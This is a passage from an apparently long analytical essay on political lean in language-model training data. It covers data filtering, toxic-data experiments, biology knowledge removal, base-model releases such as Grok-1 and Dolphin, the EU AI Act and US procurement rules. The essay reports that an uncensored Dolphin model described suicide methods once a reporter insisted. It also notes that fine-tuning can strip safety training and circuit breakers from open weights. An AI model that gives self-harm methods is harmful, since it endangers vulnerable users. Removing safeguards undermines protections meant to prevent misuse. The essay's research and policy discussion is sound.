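The age of the training text matters too. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. The models did worse on material from years far from their training text, whether earlier or later, and fine-tuning on text from the same year as the test material didn't fully correct this. Political positions change over time, so a model trained only on recent pages may be worse at representing what conservatives or progressives thought ten years ago.

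### How filters change the political mix

Any filter that removes more text from one side than the other changes the balance between them:

new left-to-right ratio = old ratio × (share of left-leaning text kept ÷ share of right-leaning text kept)

Suppose a filter keeps 95% of the left-leaning documents and 85% of the right-leaning ones. A left-to-right ratio of 1.77, as in Dolma 3, would rise to about 1.98. These percentages are invented, but developers can estimate the real ones by labelling a sample of documents before and after each filter.

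**Duplicate filters** remove copies and near-copies of a document. If 300 local newspapers print the same agency report, about one copy stays in the training data, while 300 different editorials would all stay. This reduces the influence of campaign talking points and of government-scripted news, such as the Chinese articles that Waight and colleagues studied. It also removes information about how many people repeated a message, but that matters little for breadth of opinion.

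**Quality filters** come in two main kinds. Simple ones remove text with obvious defects, such as missing punctuation or constant repetition. Others keep pages that resemble a reference collection. GPT-3's collection included Wikipedia and books, while Meta's first LLaMA model used pages that Wikipedia cites. If Wikipedia's editors cite left-leaning newspapers more often than right-leaning ones, a filter based on those pages may favor text written in the style of left-leaning newspapers.

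Such a filter can also rate text as poor quality because its style is unfamiliar. The filter Longpre and colleagues tested gave low scores to academic papers, medical research and computer code. Sermons, party leaflets and forum arguments could get low scores for the same reason, though the researchers didn't test this.

**Toxicity filters** remove insults, threats, profanity and sexual material. The crudest kind deletes every page that contains a banned word, including a page of history that quotes a slur. Longpre and colleagues mainly used Perspective API, a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. It was trained on online comments that people had rated, so it reflects the raters' values, and it sometimes marks neutral text as toxic.

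Both sides have reason to worry about such a filter. The raters looked for negativity about identity groups, among other faults, and may have counted blunt conservative statements about immigration or gender as negative. But filters can also remove text by the minorities they are meant to protect, such as posts quoting abuse they have received. Which side loses more text depends on the filter and the collection.

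**Subject filters** remove a topic whatever the tone or quality of the writing. A maker might use one to remove instructions for building weapons. The same method could remove all discussion of abortion, so the choice of subject matters more than the technique.

Longpre and colleagues applied quality and toxicity filters to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019, and compared models trained on the filtered data with one trained on the whole collection.

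| Filter | Text kept | Change in question-answering scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient quality filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Strict quality filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Lenient toxicity filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Moderate toxicity filter | 86% | −1.2% |
| Strict toxicity filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Removing the least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |

Toxicity filtering therefore made the models less capable. The researchers thought that having less text might explain some of the loss, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the strict quality filter removed more than half of the text and still slightly improved the scores. Models trained on heavily filtered text also wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to anyone building a moderation tool.

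Quality filtering made the models write more toxic text, so developers can't rely on it to reduce toxicity. One reason may be that books scored high on quality but also contained a lot of profanity and sexual content.

### Does some toxic text help?

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that including a small share of toxic text in training made toxicity easier to remove later. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added 4chan posts in steps, from none up to 25%. The posts came from "Politically Incorrect", the board that GPT-4chan had imitated. The researchers trained each version twice and gave every model the same amount of C4 text, so a shortage of clean text can't explain the results.

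They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and had them continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection that includes hostile passages about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Perspective API rated the toxicity of the continuations, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Toxicity after clean text only | Toxicity with 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
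| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the other model, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic. The difference was small after fine-tuning, and steering the models' activations produced the largest differences.

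Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents toxicity. A model has to represent more features of text than it has separate dimensions, so some features share directions in its activations. They measured how much a feature overlaps with others:

entanglement of a feature = the largest value of |its direction · another feature's direction|

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to every other feature's, and 1 if it has the same direction as another feature or the exact opposite one. In a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve features, rare features were highly entangled, and became less so as the researchers added examples of them. If a language model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity might overlap with, say, its direction for discussing religion. Pushing the model away from abuse would then also damage what it writes about religion.

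Results from the larger models gave some support to this explanation. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the models' training data had included 4chan posts.

Strong steering, which produced the score of 2.6, also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. It reduced the typical probability that the 4chan-trained model assigned to the correct next token by about 46%, compared with 24% for the model trained on clean text. Weak steering reduced that probability by only about 3% in both models, so its result is more useful.

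In Li and colleagues' experiments, the best share of 4chan posts was usually about 10%, but this figure may not apply to larger models. The larger Olmo 3 model learned from about 270 times as much text as their models did, and they advise developers to find the right share by experiment. They measured toxicity, not political lean. GPT-4chan learned the board's politics along with its insults, so developers who want to keep toxic text should take it from many sources.

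These results support keeping toxic text in a base model that someone will later turn into an assistant. If people use the base model as it is, the same text just makes its output more abusive.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A maker can keep insults and extreme opinions but still remove technical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. Their 18 models have 6.9 billion parameters each. One is the "unfiltered" model described above, and the other 17 had filtering or other interventions. For safety, they tested the models on published biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

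Their filter first looks for 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents didn't contain enough of them to need further checks. In the full version, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and removes those it labels risky. A simpler version skips the classifier and removes every document flagged by the word list. Even the full version added less than 1% to the training computation.

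| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Correct on weapons-related biology | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list and lenient classifier | 0.9% | 33.7% | 55.8% |
| Word list, with a classifier added in mid-training | 8.4% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Word list alone | 8.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |

Each biology question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing would score about 25%. Filtering with the word list alone cut the score above that level by about two thirds. The lenient filter cut it by about 40% while deleting less than 1% of documents. General ability hardly changed. There was only one model for each filter, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

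The knowledge was also hard to restore to the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, and the models still did worse on the biology questions than the unfiltered model did before any fine-tuning. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects, failed much sooner, and even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid it. The researchers did not include the lenient filter in these tests, so its resistance to fine-tuning is unknown.

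Filtering gave little protection when the information was in the prompt. Given a summary of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. EleutherAI's blog post about the research, *Deep Ignorance*, therefore recommends combining filtering with other safeguards.

Filtering worked much better for biology than it has for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because technical knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, whereas abusive text requires no particular knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence from both kinds of experiment.

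Political opinions are more like toxicity in this respect. Arguments about taxes or immigration appear all over the web, and Rozado needed only a few hundred examples to make a model partisan. Filtering out political opinions would therefore do little to stop someone from restoring them, and it wouldn't help prevent people from making weapons. A safety filter can remove the method for making a virus more infectious while keeping every argument for and against vaccine mandates.

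The biology filter removed some text unrelated to weapons. The researchers' samples include a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19 and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. A common mistake was to remove nontechnical writing about the economic and social effects of Covid-19. Lockdowns and school closures were among the most divisive issues of 2020 and 2021, so a filter that removes writing about them also removes opinion, even if nobody intends it.

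These mistakes came partly from a very cautious threshold. The classifier removed any document to which it gave a probability of risk above about 1%, whereas the lenient version used 50%. A developer could keep the cautious threshold and add another check that restores documents containing no technical methods. O'Brien and colleagues point out that extra stages can make the filter more precise, though they didn't test this one.

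### When should training stop?

Many developers, including Olmo 3's, add instructions and answers during mid-training, usually to improve test scores, so skipping post-training doesn't keep this material out. During mid-training, EleutherAI's unfiltered model improved from 42.8% to 44.9% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, but fell from 63.0% to 47.1% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The instructions may not have caused the fall, since the mid-training text also included many scientific papers, but the later model was worse at one of the things people want from a base model.

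In 2026, Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, released TrueBase, an early version of its 400-billion-parameter model, for people who want a base model without instruction data. Arcee's *Trinity Large* says that most base models "have some instruction data baked in" and describes TrueBase as an exception. Arcee also released the version from the end of pretraining.

| | Trinity-Large-TrueBase | Trinity-Large-Base |
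|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Instructions and answers | None | Apparently some, in the later phases |
| Final decline in learning rate | No | Yes |
| Main subjects | A general mix | More code, mathematics and science towards the end |

The learning rate determines how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it near the end of training so that the model settles. TrueBase's training stopped before that stage, so people who want to continue its pretraining can choose the text used for it. Arcee AI warns in *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* that they will need a lot of computing power and expertise. The model is already capable, scoring 78% on MMLU and 80% on a set of school mathematics problems.

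TrueBase is unfiltered only in the sense that it has had no assistant training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that another company, DatologyAI, selected all the text. Arcee drew the training text from a 20-trillion-token collection that included more than 8 trillion machine-written tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these were rewritten web pages, some as questions and answers. The report doesn't specify how much of this machine-written text was in the part used to train TrueBase.

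This rewriting can affect both the format and the politics of a model's responses. A model trained on enough question-and-answer pairs may respond like an assistant even if none of them were technically instructions. According to VentureBeat, the rewriting was meant to condense information. But DatologyAI also rewrites text in a more instructive tone. Doing this to an angry column removes some of its distinct voice, and the program doing the rewriting may add a political lean of its own.

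Comparing the two Trinity models can't isolate the effect of instructions on a base model, because the models also differ in learning rate and in the amount and subjects of their training text. To measure that effect, a developer would have to finish training two copies of TrueBase with the same text and the same decline in learning rate, adding instructions to the training data of only one.

Even makers who add no instructions will get some from the web, because people have been posting conversations with ChatGPT since late 2022. Using only older pages would avoid most of these conversations, but the model would know nothing about recent events. Filtering out chatbot conversations is better, as long as the filter doesn't also remove interviews and ordinary online discussions.

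The research company Nous Research has also defended base models. In its essay *The Instruct Monomyth*, subtitled "why base models matter", it complains that possibilities get "pruned from the overall simulator". In 2025 the company was training a 40-billion-parameter base model, Consilience, on computers connected over the internet. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, it calls this the largest distributed pretraining run ever and says the run verified that the method works at that scale.

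Nous then moved "from provability to performance". It began testing mixtures of open collections for its next models, and the Psyche Foundation's page lists several 4-billion-parameter models named after them. The collections include FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb2-HQ and DCLM-Baseline, all filtered for quality or educational value. This is a sensible way to get a more capable model, but it also shows that pursuing performance can lead even a company that values base models towards heavily selected text.

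### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants a base model that can write in as many political voices as possible but can't give instructions for making biological weapons. The evidence supports roughly these choices.

| Decision | Choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Old and new web pages, books, forums, and transcripts of broadcasts and speeches from all sides | Which groups and subjects are missing |
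| Duplicates | Remove near-identical copies | Whether different articles on the same event remain |
| Quality | Remove only spam and unreadable pages | The left-to-right ratio before and after |
| Toxicity | Leave toxic text in, without adding more | Whether a few forums supply most of it |
| Illegal and private material | Remove child abuse material, home addresses and phone numbers | Whether public figures' names and actions remain |
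| Weapons knowledge | Use a word list and a classifier, then restore nontechnical documents | Test scores, and samples of what the filter removed |
| Machine-written text | Add none, and remove chatbot conversations | Whether the model answers questions like an assistant |
| Stopping point | Publish one version before the learning rate falls and another after it has fallen on the same mix of text | Whether the later version has lost any variety |

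Some of these choices reduce performance. Longpre and colleagues got their best average score with a quality filter that compared pages with a reference collection, but this design omits that filter to protect unusual styles of writing. Developers who want to keep the benefit could use a broader reference collection that includes sermons, pamphlets and opinion columns from several political traditions. They would then have to decide what counts as good writing in each tradition.

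The maker can test uncertain choices on small models first. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 processors, so training one model with a filter and one without would take fewer than 400 processor-hours. The maker should judge the political effect from text the models write freely, not from their answers to questionnaires. But a small model may not show every effect. When Longpre and colleagues repeated their tests of the age of training text on a model with 20 million parameters, the effect they had found at 1.5 billion mostly disappeared.

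## What is gained and risked by releasing such a model for others to fine-tune?

A base model of this kind would be little use to most people until someone trained it to answer questions. The maker could do that training, but many people who favour release think the maker should supply the knowledge and whoever runs the model as a service should choose its values and manner.

### The case for leaving the voice to others

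In the 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, objected to one company setting the rules for everybody, though he accepted that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. He wrote that ChatGPT had "a liberal and progressive political bias", and that many open models had picked it up because their makers trained them on its answers. "Democrats deserve their model. Republicans deserve their model," he wrote, and he said the same of every other group.

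Hartford also makes the practical point that novelists need villains who do terrible things, and that many assistants won't help write them. He adds that software on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster does. The point about novelists is strong, because refusing them protects nobody. The toaster comparison holds for a private user but not for someone who puts the model online for thousands of strangers.

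In ordinary post-training, the same set of examples teaches a model to follow requests and to refuse some of them. Hartford told 404 Media, for *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, that he was "separating the alignment from the instruction tuning". His Dolphin models learn from examples without the refusals and without the answers he considers biased. Dolphin is therefore an assistant with few rules of its own, not a base model. The operator adds rules through a system prompt or through a LoRA, a small set of extra parameters that changes the model's tables of weights:

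new weights = original weights + A × B

A and B are long, thin tables. An original table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An operator could train one pair for a conservative voice and another for a progressive one, and swap them without changing the main model.

A grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the first Dolphin's computing. According to Hartford, the firm had no control over the project and could decide only whether he should thank it publicly. The grant is therefore not evidence that the firm chose Dolphin's values.

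Hartford wants Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood each to have their own AI. It seems reasonable for the two chatbots to give different answers on whether abortion is wrong, since visitors to either organisation know whose view they are getting. But that doesn't justify them giving different medical risks for the same procedure.

404 Media's tests show what can go wrong when nobody adds rules. When a reporter asked about suicide, Dolphin first gave a warning and a hotline number but described methods when the reporter insisted, while ChatGPT declined. Hartford compares his models to a knife, whose owner is responsible for its use. But holding the owner responsible does little for someone whose own request puts them in danger, and who needs a safeguard already in place.

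### What an untouched model lets researchers check

Base models are also useful to researchers. Bladon and Bent could measure how post-training changed Qwen's view of China only because Alibaba had published the base model. Published weights also stay the same, so a second researcher can repeat a test on the same model.

Openness also has supporters who aren't critics of woke AI. Abeba Birhane, who studies racial and sexist bias in training data, told 404 Media that LAION-5B, an open image collection, and the models trained on it were bad, but that "at least we know more" about them than about OpenAI's. In that example, the training data was public as well as the models. An auditor who has only a model's weights can detect a political lean but can't trace it to particular documents.

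### Grok-1

xAI provided a large test of this kind of release when it published the base model behind its first chatbot on 17 March 2024. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1*, the model has 314 billion parameters, of which about a quarter are active for any one token. Its pretraining had ended in October 2023, and it had no fine-tuning for dialogue. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, change and sell it.

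Grok-1 was unfiltered in the sense that xAI left out assistant training. It is unclear whether xAI filtered the training text, because the company described it only as "a large amount of text data" and did not publish the data or the training code.

Other people used Grok-1 too. HPC-AI Tech's *Grok-1 of PyTorch HuggingFace version is now available* describes converting the model to more widely used software, because the original tools were hard for most developers to start with. BTW Media's *xAI open-sources base model of Grok without any training code* reports that the head of Perplexity said his company would fine-tune it for conversational search. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) compared its internal structure with that of two other open models, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. These uses are worthwhile, but none involves building a chatbot with its own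 politics.

The model's size is one likely reason. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, put the download at 318 gigabytes and estimated that running the model would take about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, or four processors with 80 gigabytes each. Fine-tuning every parameter takes far more memory, because the software also has to store how each one is changing. At the common requirement of 16 bytes per parameter, Grok-1 would need about 5,000 gigabytes, or 63 such processors. A LoRA needs much less, but the model still has to fit in memory.

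The release was also of limited use for an audit. A researcher could test the base model's politics, but xAI did not publish the weights of the matching assistant. For the August 2025 release of Grok 2, the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists weights for the finished model only, with no base model and no information about the data. Neither release lets outsiders compare the weights before and after xAI's post-training, a comparison that would show what the company's campaign against wokeness had changed.

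### What each user has to pay for

A base model doesn't follow requests reliably, so anyone who wants an assistant has to pay for post-training. If ten organisations start from the same base model, each may pay for much the same work.

Hartford's *Dolphin* describes a training set of about 4.5 million examples. For a later version with only eight billion parameters, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* lists three companies that provided a total of 40 processors for training and tests, and a fourth that helped label the data. A church or a local party is unlikely to find sponsors like these.

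The cheap alternative is to train on an existing chatbot's answers, but the new model can pick up the chatbot's political lean. Hartford had complained that ChatGPT's answers passed on its politics, yet he trained Dolphin on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, after removing refusals, evasions and bias. A reader of his essay asked how he could recognise a biased answer without applying a bias of his own. This is a good objection, because a program can usually find a refusal by searching for stock phrases, but an answer about rent control that leaves out the landlord's side has no such phrase.

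Even a good filter could leave many slanted examples behind. If 1% of the 4.5 million examples touch on politics and half of those are slanted, there are 22,500 slanted examples, and a filter that caught 95% of them would miss 1,125. That is about twice the number of original answers Rozado used for the first RightWingGPT, though their effect would be weaker in such a large set, because Rozado's examples were nearly all political. Removing every political example might not be enough, since Liu and colleagues found that small models picked up their teachers' preferences from material without any explicit opinion questions.

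The base model can contribute views as well. When a user complained under Hartford's *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8x7b* that a later Dolphin still refused a request, someone, apparently Hartford, replied that the training examples contained no refusals but the base model still had its opinions. 404 Media also found that two of Hartford's models gave conflicting answers about race and IQ. One claimed "some evidence" for a racial difference in intelligence, while Dolphin called the idea a myth. Removing refusals evidently doesn't determine what a model will say when it answers.

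Developers who want a model to have their own voice should write at least the political examples themselves, and test the base model before fine-tuning it. They can use chatbot-written examples for summarising or arithmetic with less risk, preferably from several chatbots with different political leans.

### No way to take it back

xAI could withdraw the instructions behind Grok's "MechaHitler" posts within a day, and the change reached every user on X. A company can't do this with published weights. HPC-AI Tech offers its converted copy of Grok-1 on Hugging Face, and so, according to its description, does a page by the user introvoyz042, *Grok-1*. Even if xAI deleted the original, it could not delete the files on other people's computers, and the Apache licence is irrevocable.

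Other people can also undo the safety training of an open-weight model. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading therefore has to address it before release, for example by filtering the pretraining text.

The political risk is less serious than the risk that a model will give someone instructions for making a weapon. A slanted model loses users as better ones appear, and anyone can publish a version that leans the other way. Weapon instructions don't go out of date as easily, and releasing another model with different views does nothing to counteract them.

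### Who answers for the result?

Grok-1's Apache licence imposes few duties and has no conditions about politics or safety. People who pass on a modified version must include the licence and copyright notice and state what they changed, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok AI has now been open sourced*. xAI offers no warranty and accepts no liability. Some other licences are stricter, and their terms carry over to models built on the licensed model. Hartford published Dolphin's data for any use, but the Dolphin versions based on Meta's first LLaMA models could not be used commercially.

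Many makers also put a disclaimer in the model card, the page that describes a published model. In the card for *Dolphin 2.2 70b*, Hartford warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests, advises operators to add their own "alignment layer" before offering it as a service, and holds users responsible for what they create. The warning is honest, but an operator who ignores the advice breaks no condition. A card would be more useful to a fine-tuner if it also gave the sources of the training text and the model's measured political lean.

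The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, doesn't settle who that is after someone else has modified the model. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A fine-tuner becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market. As a rough sign of such a change, the Commission uses computation:

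computation used for fine-tuning ÷ computation used for the original training > 1/3

If the number of parameters stays the same, this is roughly the ratio of fine-tuning text to pretraining text. The larger Olmo 3 model had about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, so a fine-tuner would need more than about 1.8 trillion to exceed the threshold. The second RightWingGPT used about 14 million, counting both passes through its data.

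When fine-tuners can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so someone fine-tuning Grok-1 would reach the threshold at roughly 70 billion tokens.

| Who | Main duties as a model provider |
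|---|---|
| Maker of an open-source base model | Copyright policy and a public summary of the training text |
| Maker of a model with systemic risk, open or not | Full documentation, risk assessment, incident reports and security |
| Fine-tuner below the threshold | Usually none |
| Fine-tuner above the threshold | Documentation of the changes and the new data, plus the risk duties if the original model had systemic risk |

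The lighter duties in the first row apply only if the licence is free and open and the maker doesn't charge for the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Someone who builds a fine-tuned model into a chatbot may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems, and other EU laws still apply.

Computation is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have seen fine-tuning on fairly small data sets quickly make a material difference to what a model can do. The Commission calls the threshold "indicative", so a smaller modification could in principle make the fine-tuner a provider. Political lean isn't part of the test. Someone who fine-tunes a neutral model to promote a party's views will usually not become its provider, and the original maker's duties don't cover the new slant.

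Of these duties, the most useful to a politically minded fine-tuner is the requirement to publish a summary of the training text, which applies even to open-source makers. xAI's one-line description of Grok-1's data is unlikely to qualify as a "sufficiently detailed" summary. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

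The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office intends to use its formal powers when voluntary talks with a company fall short, CADE reports in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

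Legal questions aside, it makes sense to assign responsibility according to control. Only the maker can decide what the base model learns from and whether to publish it. The fine-tuner chooses the examples that shape how it answers, and the operator decides who can use it and with what safeguards. Hartford is right that the maker shouldn't answer for every later use, but "you are responsible" is a poor defense for a maker who knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway.

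### Do many slanted models balance one another?

If every group had its own model, as Hartford hopes, the slants might balance one another even though no single model was neutral. This works less well if the models share a base. Suppose, as a simplification, that the leans from different stages add up:

lean of a model = lean of the shared base + lean from its own fine-tuning

A base model might score −0.3 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a progressive group fine-tunes it by −0.5 and a conservative group by +0.5, the resulting models score −0.8 and +0.2, which still average −0.3. Adding more such pairs wouldn't change the average. Gaps and factual errors in the base would also persist across the fine-tuned versions, as would a lean that many fine-tuners borrow from the same chatbot. Variety therefore requires several base models trained on different text, as well as many fine-tuned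 versions of one.

People would also have to use more than one model, or at least not always the one that agrees with them. Even if half of all answers came from conservative models and half from progressive ones, hardly anyone would experience that balance if users got nine in ten of their answers from their own side. Since Fisher, Feng and colleagues' conservative chatbot barely moved Republicans who already agreed with it, the main harm from this sorting may be that people miss arguments that would have changed their minds, rather than that they become more extreme. Months of agreement could still affect people differently from one short conversation.

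It is unclear how many people would choose a chatbot for its politics. Gab's chatbot has remained a fringe tool, and users may care more about price, quality or which chatbot comes with their phone. If most people stay with a few general assistants, partisan models will do little to divide the public or to offset any bias in those assistants.

Under Hartford's plan, the operator, rather than the user, often chooses the model's values. Employees or pupils who use an assistant supplied by their company or school may not know that anyone has chosen its politics, and may have no other assistant to use.

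## What does the US government now require of the models it buys?

The US government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. Its rules bind federal agencies and their suppliers, but don't restrict what those suppliers sell to anyone else. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a model's political lean has no effect on its maker's duties.

### Two principles and an exception

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

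The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

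The exception covers judgments that the user asks for, such as those in a conservative newspaper column written on request, and judgments that the user can easily find out about. The order therefore lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

The order doesn't define "intentionally". A developer who rewards progressive answers in preference training has clearly encoded a judgment on purpose, unlike one whose model absorbed a mild lean from web text. Many developers fall between these cases because they know from published tests that their models lean left and have only partly corrected it.

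The administration justified the order with three incidents: the pictures of Vikings and other historical figures with the wrong race or sex, the answer about misgendering and a nuclear apocalypse, and a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the aim as protecting Americans from outputs that ideology has made less accurate. Trump said at the signing that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

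There is a good case for such a rule. Officials use these models to summarise evidence and answer the public, and any buyer may turn down a product that gets history wrong. The order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But all three incidents involve faults that conservatives complain about, and the only dogma named in the neutrality principle is a progressive one. The order doesn't mention Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, which appeared 15 days before the signing.

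### What vendors must document

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a card describing the model, the wider system or the data, which often includes a summary of the training and test scores
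- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, for example in a chatbot that serves the public. This can include system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which is the method Anthropic uses. An agency can also ask a vendor that resells another company's model to disclose any fine-tuning or filters of its own.

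Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights" where practicable. This is a minor limitation, because they can test a model's answers without its weights. A more serious one is that most of the evidence comes from the vendors, whose own bias scores tend to look better than outside test results. The memo also sets no minimum score for models.

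The memo's tone is much less political than the order's. It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* notes that "woke" appears only in the order's title, and that the guidance resembles the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts. Under the memo, agencies should make the documentation a condition of payment, and can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where they can. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

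### How the wording changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for agencies across the government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI purchases.

| Document | Wording on neutrality |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and no intentionally encoded partisan judgments unless prompted or accessible |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" |
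| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to supply a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", with DEI named again |
| GSA's second draft, June 2026 | A ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, and a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Pentagon memo, October 2026 | The order's principles, with template wording for contracts |

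The GSA's final contract clause on AI took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. It drops the first draft's ban on embedding partisan judgments (draft wording from JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*).

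The order's ban covers only what a developer intentionally encodes in a model, and an agency can rarely prove intent. GSA's tests instead examine what the model writes. A political lean picked up accidentally from web text would not break the ban, but it could still show up in a GSA test as unsolicited ideological content.

The government can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Vendors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. The executive order charges a vendor for the cost of shutting down a model after a termination for noncompliance. In a concession to vendors, GSA capped this charge at 25% of the value of the affected order.

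The order remains in force even though GSA has dropped its wording from the clause. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was. But she said GSA could do only so much while the order stands. Vendors must still supply documents related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

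The Pentagon stayed closer to the original. In a memo of 20 October, John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, described compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the memo comes with three templates: a form for choosing which documents to request, instructions to vendors, and wording for the contract itself. Military buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. The same company could therefore promise ideological neutrality in a Pentagon contract and reasonable efforts to be accurate in a contract through GSA.

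### What vendors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of them about control over the models. Contractors often sell access to models that other companies trained, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents such contractors, wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia warned that the draft would shut out open models, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government and no way to meet its terms. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, also called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable.

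GSA accepted much of this. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, so someone who just publishes a model's weights should have none.

Other comments concerned the meaning of bias. The trade group ACT (2026) asked GSA to clarify that the principles didn't cover "ordinary, good-faith training-data decisions". The request was reasonable because every quality or toxicity filter can change the balance between left-leaning and right-leaning text. BSA, which represents software companies, asked the government to use widely available tests instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards".

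### Does the government's buying power spread its views?

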